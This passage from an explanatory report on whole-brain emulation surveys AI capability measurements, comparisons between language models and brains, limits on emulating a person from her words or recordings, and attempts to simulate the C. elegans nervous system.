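In November, however, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

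Reports from inside the companies give a similar impression. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous AI work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It found that AI handled much shorter tasks in real work than the curve suggested, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. Real projects are probably harder partly because they don't come as clear instructions with checkable results.

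### Persuasion

Persuasion has no single right answer, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds or give money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human experts included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when they could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

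The AI's main advantage seems to have been that it could produce a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The experiments used only typed conversation, so they did not test whether AI would beat a canvasser on a doorstep, who can use her voice and face. They also provide little evidence about whether AI can keep a friendship or manage a team, where the effects of a conversation may not appear for months.

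### Perception and movement

In the October 2025 scores, GPT-5 had full marks for transcribing speech but none for hearing the separate sounds within words, a skill that includes judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. It could recognise many images but scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mental rotation. Newer systems may do better. In October 2026, the payments company Block introduced Dessa, a speech model trained only on recorded conversations and no text. Block claims that Dessa can listen while it talks and can hear sarcasm, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

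Hendrycks and colleagues left movement out of their ten abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) presents their list alongside a fuller one from the same tradition, whose 16 broad abilities include smell, touch, the sense of one's own movements, and physical coordination. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, gives sensing and movement a separate score because the body is so central to human thinking.

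Leaving movement out of a copy of the brain would be a large omission, because the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, is best known for coordinating movement. Robots are making progress on particular jobs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But people can also cope with much less predictable places than a production line, such as a stranger's kitchen.

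### Lasting memory

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, even though chatbots can refer back to what someone told them. Training sets a language model's internal values, called weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. What the user says goes into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. If an earlier conversation is no longer in the window, the model retains nothing from it. Many products therefore save notes and put them back into the window later, or search old conversations for relevant passages.

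Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. Long context windows take a lot of computation and don't scale well to weeks of accumulated experience. Searching a store of documents can recover a fact, but it doesn't make the system more skilled. The special set-up that helped Astra so much on ARC-AGI-3 has the same limitation, because it preserves reasoning between moves without altering the weights. Playing a hundred games would not in itself improve the model.

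In 1953, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events. He could still reason and converse, and over several days he became better at tracing a shape in a mirror, although he never remembered having practised. An AI model with fixed weights lacks even that kind of learning, but its context window gives it a word-for-word record of a very long conversation, which Molaison did not have.

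Continual learning is the name for attempts to let a model keep learning after its main training. The obvious method is to go on adjusting the weights, but the same weights store everything the model already knows, so new material tends to damage old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a separate memory module, perhaps a LoRA adapter, which leaves a large table of weights W untouched and adds a small correction:

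W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow tables with far fewer entries than W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A have a width of 8, the adapter contains 65,536 adjustable values, or 0.4 percent of the roughly 16.8 million in W. The adapter takes little compute to train and is easy to remove, but it can hold less new knowledge.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) combined this method with self-study in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their model read a passage, wrote its own study material about it, and trained an adapter on that material, then answered questions without seeing the passage again. Training on the passage alone produced 33.5 percent correct answers. After the researchers rewarded the model for writing more useful study material, it answered 47 percent correctly. However, learning several passages in a row gradually made the model worse at the earlier ones, whereas people,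 though they also forget, can usually learn a new colleague's name without forgetting the names they already know.

### Does the same performance mean the same process?

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it:

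output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The list v_j holds the information from token j that can be passed on, and the weight a_ij sets how much of it goes to token i. For each token i, the weights add up to 1. A second step transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

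The units in this calculation are numbers in a table and do not spike, which is one reason such a model earns almost no points on the biology scale. A transformer also works in steps and does nothing between requests, while a brain is always active and can depend on millisecond differences in timing. Attention can retrieve an exact phrase from hundreds of pages earlier, whereas a person who had read the same pages would mostly remember the gist.

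AI systems also learn differently from brains. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all of them together. In a brain, synapses keep changing throughout life, largely in response to local activity. A brain also has to keep a body alive, so hunger, pain and tiredness constantly affect what it does. A chatbot can write convincingly about hunger, but falling blood sugar plays no part in what it writes.

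AI systems and brains could still be similar at a more abstract level, just as a laptop and a console can run the same game on different circuits. Researchers have looked for such a similarity by comparing the internal states of language models with brain activity.

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. Most of the recordings came from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen caused by brain activity. The researchers gave each model the same sentences, recorded the activity of its units, and fitted a weighted sum of that activity to predict the brain's response. They then tested the predictions on sentences they had not used for fitting. The best transformers predicted nearly 100 percent of the explainable variation (the part that is not measurement noise)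 in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better.

Language models' success at predicting brain activity may be less impressive than it sounds. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings. Brain scan signals change slowly, so two sentences read close together produce similar signals whatever they mean. The earlier study had split the sentences at random, which often put one neighbour in the training data and another in the test data. Under that split, a simple feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. The paper then kept neighbouring sentences together and focused on scans of people reading short passages. In those scans, sentence length and position, plus fixed lists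 of numbers representing word meanings, explained most of what the trained models could predict, while context and sentence structure added only a little.

Apart from that score, convergence is plausible because people and language models both have to keep track of who did what to whom, and training may push systems that face the same problem towards similar solutions. Astra's notes from ARC-AGI-3 fit this idea. They show that it worked out the rules of each game and planned from a compact description of the situation, much as a careful human player might. ARC Prize also observed that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally needs about as many actions as a person.

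AI systems' strengths and weaknesses suggest that they do not work as people do, since similar systems should fail in more similar ways. A human researcher who could complete all the engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would be unlikely to give up on the main question within hours and leave half the budget unspent. The AI in the persuasion study owed much of its success to a speed and volume that no human speaker could match. On current evidence, language models and brains probably represent some of the same information about words and sentences, but there is little reason to think that they process it in the same steps.

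A language model would not be an emulation even if it predicted brain scans perfectly. Predicting a brain signal from a weighted sum of the model's internal values shows only that those values contain information related to the signal, not that the model and the brain get from one state to the next by the same rule. Functional MRI also combines the activity of many neurons over several seconds, so very different processes could produce the same reading. As with emulations, disturbing both systems and comparing the effects would be a stronger test. If researchers disabled part of a language model and it then made the same kinds of mistakes as patients with damage to a particular brain area, that would be better evidence of a shared process than any correlation with scans.

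## Could an AI trained on a person's words or brain activity become an emulation of that person?

An AI trained on everything a person has written and said could become a very good imitation of her, but her words contain too little information to determine what goes on inside her brain. Recordings of brain activity contain much more. A model trained on such recordings from mice can predict how their neurons respond to kinds of images that weren't in its training data. In living people, though, scientists can currently record too few individual neurons to build an emulation this way.

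### The diary argument

Like the model in Zanichelli and colleagues' example, a language model trained on Anna's diary would have to invent any childhood memory she left out. Many internal arrangements would predict the text equally well, and training wouldn't favour the one that resembles her brain. The diary also isn't enough to identify her brain, since people with quite different memories could have written the same words.

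The argument has a simple mathematical form. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so D bits can distinguish 2^D diaries, and B bits can distinguish 2^B brains. The average number of brains that fit each diary is then

2^B / 2^D = 2^(B − D)

If specifying a brain took 12 bits (B) and the diary supplied 10 (D), four different brains would fit the diary. The number of brains that fit depends on how much larger B is than D.

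### A lifetime of speech against the brain's synapses

Speech can provide more data than a diary, because most people talk far more than they write. In Rajalakshmi (2026), *Are we talking less?*, the psychologist Matthias Mehl puts the average at about 12,700 spoken words a day, based on 22 studies with some 2,200 participants. His 2007 estimate was 15,900. At 12,700 words a day, a person would speak about 325 million words over 70 years.

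Each word carries less information than its length suggests, because readers and listeners can often guess what comes next. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use one bit per letter and five letters per word, or five bits per word. *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families* estimates 5.7 bits per word for English.

The usual estimate of how much information a synapse's strength can store is about 4.7 bits, from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They compared pairs of synapses that one neuron had made on the same branch of another in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of activity, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength. The two synapses in each pair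 were nearly the same size. Synapses as a whole varied in size by a factor of 60, a range that fits about 26 distinguishable strengths at that precision (2^4.7 ≈ 26).

| What is counted | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech over 70 years | 325 million words × 5 bits | 1.6 billion |
| All purposeful behaviour over 70 years | 10 bits per second, 16 hours a day | 15 billion |
| Synaptic strengths in the neocortex | 164 trillion synapses × 4.7 bits | 770 trillion |

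The synaptic strengths come to nearly half a million times as many bits as the speech. The middle row uses Zheng and Meister's estimate that people type, play games and memorise cards at roughly 10 bits per second, and its total is still about 50,000 times smaller than the total for the synaptic strengths. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts which key a typist presses but not how hard she presses it or whether she blinks, because neither changes the text. Such details could still reveal something about Anna that an imitator might want.

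In a 2012 blog post, *How many persons can there be*, Anders Sandberg assumed that a person reveals 10,000 bits per second by moving or not moving. He also estimated that specifying which neurons connect to which in a brain would take about 23,000 trillion bits. People can lose some connections without becoming someone else, so he supposed that any brain sharing 90 percent of a person's connections would still be that person. This tolerance only reduces the requirement to about 20,000 trillion bits, because the 90 percent must still be specified. Collecting that much at his rate would take some 63,000 years.

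Sandberg's total is probably too high. He took a quadrillion synapses, the top of the usual range, and assumed that any neuron could connect to any other, whereas most real connections are local and follow patterns. The figure in the table is also uncertain, because it applies a measurement from a small piece of rat hippocampus to the whole human neocortex. But even a hundredfold error in either calculation would not close the gap.

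### How much of that detail is Anna's own?

A better objection is that these totals measure the wrong thing, because a builder who already had a typical human brain in software would need only the information that turns it into Anna's. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on the website gwern.net, argues that this could be a small fraction of the total, because people share most of their genes, their perceptual world and the basic organisation of their brains. Many synaptic details may also make no difference to behaviour. For instance, patients typically recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half the brain to treat severe epilepsy.

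The essay also cites a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who tested how much people retain from reading and from looking at pictures. Extended over 70 years, his results give about 1.4 billion bits of lasting memory. Zheng and Meister reached a similar conclusion by another method, calculating that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive, according to Scientific American. The 770 trillion bits are better understood as an upper bound on what a brain could hold, which is how *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* treats the same kind of calculation, synapses times bits per synapse.

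If Landauer is roughly right, the gap vanishes, because Anna's lifetime of speech contains about as many bits as her lasting memories. But her speech doesn't contain all of those memories, because she tells some stories fifty times and others never, and most of the bits come from her choice of words about everyday matters. Suppose she burnt her hand at the age of six in one of ten kitchens. Recording which kitchen takes only 3.3 bits, but if she never says which, the rest of her conversation may contain no evidence of it. Using information about other people to fill in the missing detail yields whatever is most common, which will often be wrong for a particular person.

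The reply works better for Anna's personality. Sandberg estimated that measuring the five standard personality traits to within 1 percent would take only 33 bits, and a person's temperament affects so much of what she says that a modest sample of her writing may reveal it. A model could therefore convincingly imitate how Anna argues or jokes while making up much of her past.

So the diary argument shows that words alone can't determine a brain at the level of synapses, but not that Anna's friends would notice the difference, and it doesn't cover richer data. The reply is also limited, because even if the personal part of a mind is small enough to fit in a diary, a language model that absorbed all of it would still process it in its own way, so it would still be a simulation. The builder in the book example could use the diary as corrections only because she already had a working emulation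 of a typical human brain, which nobody has in reality.

### Imitating a thousand real people

Experiments on imitating real people have become much more careful since 2024. The best-known is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since revised the paper and rerun the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model one person's material at a time, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions whose answers they had withheld. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

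| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given only age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The original version became known for its 85 percent score, which is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' agreement with themselves. In the new results, that ratio is 87 percent for interviews alone and 92 percent for the combination. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because always giving the most common answer would already score 75 percent. The models do improve on that baseline, though, and the combined model's answers matched its own subject's answers 73 percent of the time but matched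 those of a model with no information about the person only 64 percent of the time.

Much of the gain seems to come from broad facts about the person. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. They estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in another four. For example, if an interview mentions that someone is a full-time student, a model can predict that she has no supervisor at work without any access to how she thinks.

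The models predicted people's choices poorly in the economic games, in which players decide how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined model's predictions were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than predicting the group average for everyone (0.28). The participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The models tended to play too rationally, and neither interview nor survey data corrected this. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake.

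A harder test produced worse results. Researchers call a model of this kind a "digital twin". It uses one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). (The "digital twin brain" that Zhang's team proposes is unrelated.) In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited back people who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each person's twin answered the same questions.

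The researchers scored accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which is statistically indistinguishable, and a model told nothing about the person scored 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629. The twins did a little better at ranking people, that is, at predicting who would score higher than whom. There the average correlation was 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

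Peng and colleagues also criticised the original interview study because its data were not public, so outsiders could not check whether the interviews had given the answers away. The revised version describes how the researchers removed overlapping questions, which partly answers the objection. The remaining difference probably has several causes, including a newer model and different ways of scoring. But the questions Park's team withheld for testing were mostly of a familiar type, about politics, religion and family, while Peng's team put people in situations their earlier answers hadn't covered. This fits the diary argument, which implies that a simulation should do well on familiar questions and poorly on new ones. Neither team asked about private memories, where a twin should do worst.

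### Centaur and the dispute over cognition

Centaur is meant to predict the behaviour of people in general. To build it, Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. For most of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models that psychologists had designed for each task did. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to a task's story or structure. The researchers hoped it would be a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

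Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but question what that shows. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which a person arrives at a choice. The same method could be used to fit a model to any record of behaviour, including one that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't if both make the same choices. In its view, Centaur's makers assume functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of.

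The critics have the better case on emulation, even if functionalism is true. A functionalist could accept a mind made of silicon but would still want its internal states to affect one another as a person's do, and a list of choices is not enough to establish how those states interact. Binz and colleagues reported that the extra training made Centaur's internal values better at predicting brain scans, but this adds only weak support because the reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues has made such correlations harder to interpret.

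### Training on brain activity

Brain recordings avoid part of the problem, since they show some of the states between what an animal perceives and what it does. The most impressive model so far is of the mouse's visual cortex. Wang and colleagues, also writing in *Nature* in 2025, used calcium imaging to record neurons while mice watched videos, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. The network has a large core trained on several mice and smaller parts fitted to each animal. For a new mouse, they refitted only the smaller parts, which took far less recording than training a new network from scratch.

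This is a small-scale example of the argument from shared structure. The core supplies what mouse visual systems have in common, and a short recording supplies the individual differences. The model was trained on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to moving dots and patterns of visual noise, which it had not been trained on. The values it learned for each neuron were related to the cell's anatomical type, although the training data contained no anatomy.

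The anatomical result is the best evidence that learning from activity can recover something about the underlying biology, but it's still far from recovering the mechanism. The model's core consists of artificial units, with no counterparts for the mouse's individual synapses, so two neurons in the model can respond correctly without influencing each other as they do in the animal. New images are also a fairly small change in conditions, because the same eye and cortex process them in much the same way. A drug, an injury or a month of learning changes the brain itself, and a model fitted to an intact brain over a few sessions has no rule for predicting the effects. The model also covers only vision, so it could not generate the mouse's decisions about where to go.

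Models of human brain scans have the same difficulty, and their data are much coarser. In the 2025 Algonauts competition, teams trained models on dozens of hours of functional MRI from each of four people watching films and television. The winning model predicted scans more accurately for new episodes of a sitcom used in training than for kinds of film that were not.

Other researchers want to use brain recordings to improve AI, without copying anyone. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 review led by Patrick Mineault, discusses this among other proposals. In its simplest form, training would minimise two errors at once:

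total error = task error + λ × brain error

Task error measures how badly the system does its job, brain error measures how far its internal values are from predicting recorded brain activity, and λ sets how much brain error counts. Researchers hope the system would pick up human ways of representing the world and so make fewer mistakes that seem bizarre to people. If this worked, the AI would have some habits typical of human brains. Those habits would come from whoever was scanned, probably averaged over many people. Even with a high λ, the system could achieve a low combined error without any neuron-like parts.

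### What Anna could provide while alive

Anna could spend hundreds of hours in a scanner without harm, and electrodes on her scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) could track faster changes in her brain activity. Neither method can pick out individual neurons. Recording those would require electrodes inside her brain, which doctors place only for medical reasons.

Zheng and Meister's figures allow a rough estimate of how much information those electrodes would collect. A spike carries about 2 bits, and a typical cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behaviour. A probe recording 100 neurons would therefore collect about 1,000 bits per second, a hundred times what Anna reveals by typing. At that rate, collecting as much information as the synapses hold, 770 trillion bits, would take about 24,000 years, even if the probe never recorded the same information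 twice.

If we recorded from a million neurons, as calcium imaging has done in mice, it would take less than two and a half years. But that is only about one in 86,000 of Anna's neurons, and the extra bits would mostly be about those cells. Recording them in more detail would not show how a distant region is wired. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings made without deliberate disturbance often don't determine a model's parameters, even for the neurons they cover.

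Words and recordings seem more useful for supplementing a brain scan than for replacing one. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* discusses whether diaries could help restore a person whose brain had been imperfectly preserved. For example, if damaged tissue left two possible ways to reconnect a group of neurons, a builder could run both versions and keep the one that remembered an event from the person's diary. This would require a nearly complete map of the brain and a reliable way to simulate its activity from that map.

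## Why has a worm with 300 neurons not been fully emulated?

The simplest test of whole-brain emulation is *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), a transparent worm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, or 300 by some recent counts. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a model of that size. Yet existing models reproduce only a small part of the worm's behaviour, mainly crawling and steering towards a chemical. A real worm crawls forwards and backwards, searches for food, follows chemical and temperature gradients, and sleeps. It also learns to approach smells it has encountered with food and to avoid those it has encountered with harm.

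### A wiring diagram of no particular worm

The 1986 map took about 15 years to make. The biologist John White and his colleagues traced each neuron by hand, in coloured pen on printed electron-microscope images, because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells.

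White's team assembled this wiring diagram from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, so no single animal had this wiring. The diagram also had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 reconstruction, earlier attempts to complete the diagram had assumed without justification that some neurons were typical of others.

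Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes* analyses eight of them, all genetically identical hermaphrodites of different ages. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite research in which as many as 40 to 50 percent of the connections differed between hermaphrodites of the same age. Neurons mostly touch the same neighbours in every worm, but they don't always form synapses where they touch. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour, but they mean that a model built from several worms describes a typical worm at best.

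Like other connectomes, the worm's wiring diagram doesn't directly show how strong each connection is. It also doesn't show how fast each connection acts, and it often doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another.

### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, which began in 2011, tried to build the whole animal in software. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour arises from its physiology. The project's 2018 overview, also called *OpenWorm*, describes two main parts. The program Sibernetic simulates the body and the fluid or gel around it, and the program c302 simulates the neurons with models that range from simple to highly detailed.

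OpenWorm's detailed neuron models needed ion channel measurements that mostly didn't exist. Researchers usually measure a channel by patch clamping, in which they press a fine glass pipette against a cell and record the current. They had done this for only a few of the worm's channels, so OpenWorm had to estimate the others from similar channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues review, the simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from its neurons to its body, so the neurons receive no information about how the body is bending or what it has bumped into. OpenWorm still aims to make the simulated worm follow chemicals, follow temperature and learn.

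In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) praise OpenWorm's attempt but conclude that data "was the limiting factor all along." OpenWorm could not infer the missing neuron properties from the worm's movements, because many different combinations of those properties produce the same movement. The project seems to have plans to fill some of the gaps, since its *Master Reference List* links its design documents to research on neuropeptides and to single-neuron recordings for testing the model.

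### BAAIWorm

The most complete model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It reuses OpenWorm's neuron shapes and body but adds the feedback that OpenWorm lacked. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive its muscles, and its movement changes how much of the chemical it senses next. The details below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Part | What the model contains | How its builders set it |
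|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 136 neurons in compartments under 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel | Checked five neurons against patch-clamp recordings, and gave the others values according to their functional group |
| Connections | Synapses and gap junctions | Took the layout from the connectome, then adjusted the properties until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging |
| Body | 96 muscles and a soft body of 3,341 small tetrahedra | Used anatomical data |
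| Surroundings | Fluid and a chemical to find | Simplified the physics so that the model runs at 30 frames per second |

The builders checked the network by calculating how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together, then comparing these correlations with those in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, the square root of which gives a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a moderately good match, but the builders had already tuned the connections to calcium recordings. They also didn't require each connection's effect to agree with the neurotransmitter that the real neuron releases. Some connections in the model may therefore excite where the worm's inhibit, with other errors offsetting the difference.

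The simulated worm in BAAIWorm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. When its builders removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, the network's activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well, so its movement does not come from the simulated body alone. But the model includes only 136 of the 302 neurons, or 45 percent, far below the 90 percent that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model. It also does not learn, and it does not represent any individual worm.

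Realistic movement is also weaker evidence of an accurate emulation than it seems. In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fruit fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though the worm's nervous system did not evolve to control legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's. BAAIWorm does connect its model of the worm's neurons to a model of the worm's own body, but its zigzag movement alone can't show that those neurons work as they do in the animal.

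### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A more direct test is to activate a neuron in a living worm and see which others respond. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this for most of the head, which contains 188 of the worm's neurons. They genetically altered worms so that every neuron responded to light and glowed when active. They held each worm still under a microscope and aimed a brief pulse of light at a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, while filming the rest.

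The experiments covered 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head, counting A to B and B to A separately. In 1,310 of the pairs covered, or 6 percent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Neurons directly connected to the activated neuron were more likely to respond than distant ones, as expected from the wiring. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others despite having almost no wired connection to them.

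A signal can take several routes through the network, so a missing synapse doesn't by itself rule out a response. Randi and colleagues therefore built a model that added up all the routes. It used the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and took the sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from gene activity. They scored its predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

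A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0. The researchers then used software to find the connection strengths and signs that best fit the measurements, without adding any connections absent from the wiring diagram. The score improved, but the fit was still poor.

This result calls for caution. The altered worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The same neuron also responded differently from trial to trial. The model needed assumptions about timing and about how neurons combine their inputs, and errors in those assumptions would make the wiring look less informative than it is. Still, the measured responses were better than any wiring-based model at predicting which neurons would be active together without stimulation.

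### Signals that bypass the synapses

Part of the mismatch comes from neuropeptides. A neuron can release these small proteins outside its synapses, and they drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Because there is no junction between the two cells, a wiring diagram shows no connection.

The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. The shortest wired routes to them take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appeared in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides, the three responses weakened or disappeared.

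They found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants, and they consider this number a minimum. Some of the signals arrived in less than a second, so neuropeptides were carrying signals between neurons much as synapses do, in addition to their slower effects as neuromodulators.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides. They count more than 300 neuropeptides in the worm and about 150 receptors of the main type, and report that researchers have matched 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps which neurons could signal to which others through neuropeptides, and shows that some neurons are hubs with very many such links.

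Adding these signals would probably not be enough. Responses in the mutants, which lack most of this signalling, matched the wiring more closely than those in normal worms, but the match was still poor. The remaining mismatch could come from plasticity, differences between individual worms, or wrong assumptions in the model.

### Predicting activity from recordings alone

Another option is to ignore the wiring and learn to predict the worm's neural activity directly from recordings. Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, combined calcium imaging of 284 worms from eight sets of experiments. They trained artificial networks on the first half of each recording to predict every neuron's activity two-thirds of a second ahead, and tested them on the second half.

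A very simple rule, that nothing will change, was hard to beat over such a short time. Only the recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, did better. Their errors shrank steadily with more data. For the type that benefited most, the relationship was roughly

error ∝ (amount of data)^−0.65

so doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such a model can follow the worm's activity for up to about 20 seconds by using its own predictions as input. They estimate that predicting 180 steps (two minutes) instead of 20 would take about 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms. Their estimate matches the assumption that predicting nine times further ahead requires an error nine times smaller, since 9^(1/0.65) is about 29. This assumption may be optimistic, because if the worm's nervous system is chaotic, reducing the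 error that much would extend the prediction by much less than nine times.

The recordings also have large gaps. Researchers could identify an average of 34 to 110 neurons per worm, depending on the set, and 55 of the 302 neurons never appeared in any of the eight sets. Because the test used later recordings of the same worms, it doesn't show how well a model would predict activity in a worm that wasn't in its training data. The models also receive no information about what the worm senses or does. Even if they could predict neural activity for hours, they would still be simulations rather than emulations.

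### The proposal to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues want to measure how each of the worm's neurons turns its inputs into an output. Researchers would stimulate neurons singly and in combination, record the effects in all the others, and use machine learning to find a rule for each neuron. Each rule would include the effects of signals arriving through synapses, gap junctions and drifting neuropeptides. They would then combine the rules in a simulated body. To succeed, the model would have to behave like the worm in a wide range of conditions and respond to any disturbance as the worm would.

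This plan depends on a large supply of nearly interchangeable worms. Haspel and colleagues calculate that one automated set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. At that rate, the 8,400 worms in the estimate above would take about two months. A set-up running all year, with about ten minutes per worm and one stimulus every 30 seconds, could deliver about a million stimuli. Testing each of the 4.5 million possible groups of three neurons once would therefore take more than four years. Several set-ups could share the work, but they could not test combinations of every size, so the models would have to predict the results for the rest.

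In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found no organisation dedicated to emulating the worm and no published budget for the proposal. Existing recordings are much smaller than the proposal requires. One of the best sets covers about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 freely moving worms, recorded for about 16 minutes per worm. No large set covers 90 percent of the worm's neurons.

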